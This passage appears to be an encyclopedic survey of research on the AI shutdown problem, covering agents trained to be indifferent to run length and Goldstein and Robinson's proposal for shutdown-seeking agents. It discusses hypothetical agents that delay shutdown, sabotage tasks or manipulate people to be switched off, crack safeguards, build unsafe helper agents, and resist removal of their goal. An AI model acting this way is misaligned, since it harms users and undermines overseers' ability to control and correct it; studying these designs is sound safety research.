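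In April 2026 Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, published results on agents trained to have same-length preferences in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length they ran, and to choose between lengths almost at random. Thorstad sees a more general drawback in choosing this way. In Thorstad's example, an ordinary agent always presses the button because it then has time to collect more coins. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chooses each length half the time collects only about 50 on average, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

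Thorstad compares these agents to someone who decides not to pay tax because they would rather have kept the money whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning is bad because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that the tax dodger prefers staying out of jail, whereas the agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency well, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, because the people using the agent do care how many coins it collects.

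### Agents that want to end

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents whose only final goal is shutdown. Such an agent can satisfy all four of the original axioms. One version gets a reward of −1 at every step until shutdown and 0 afterwards, so its utility for a history is minus the number of steps before shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson cite Martin and colleagues' result that an agent whose rewards are all negative will choose certain death if it can.

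*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent like this is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson therefore make it harder for the agent to shut down. For example, people could lock its shutdown button in a safe and open the safe once the agent had done enough work. If the agent learned to crack the safe's code, it would use this dangerous skill to switch itself off.

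They argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing and less likely to lead to endless precautions. An agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep counting them forever in case it has made a mistake. An agent that has shut down can't take further precautions, although it might take some beforehand if it thought an attempt could fail.

The zero point of the reward scale still matters in training. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving the agent a large reward whenever it presses its shutdown button. If that reward is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, pressing the button immediately is worth 10. But if a designer adds c to the reward for every step, pressing immediately is worth 10 + c and never pressing is worth 10c, so the agent would never press the button if c were above about 1.11.

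Nate Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents in 2015 because they would manipulate people into shutting them down. Other critics add that if causing serious harm is the quickest way to get shut down, the agent has a reason to cause it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step, its task takes 100 steps, and sabotage would get it shut down after 10. It prefers sabotage because its total reward would be −10 instead of −100.

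Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, leaving the agent running with too little computing power to do anything. If the shutdown took 200 steps, sabotage would be worth −210 and the agent would do its task. This works for every kind of misbehaviour the designers foresee, as long as the agent expects them to respond this way. Goldstein and Robinson accept that designers will sometimes fail, but they expect most failures to end with the agent switched off, so the designers can fix the problem and try again. This is less reassuring if the agent can do great damage before anyone switches it off.

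A further objection is that the agent might create other agents to help it finish sooner, and these might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the agent would have the same reasons people have to make its helpers safe. But an agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what its helpers do afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that the agent may resist attempts to remove its goal of shutting down, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.
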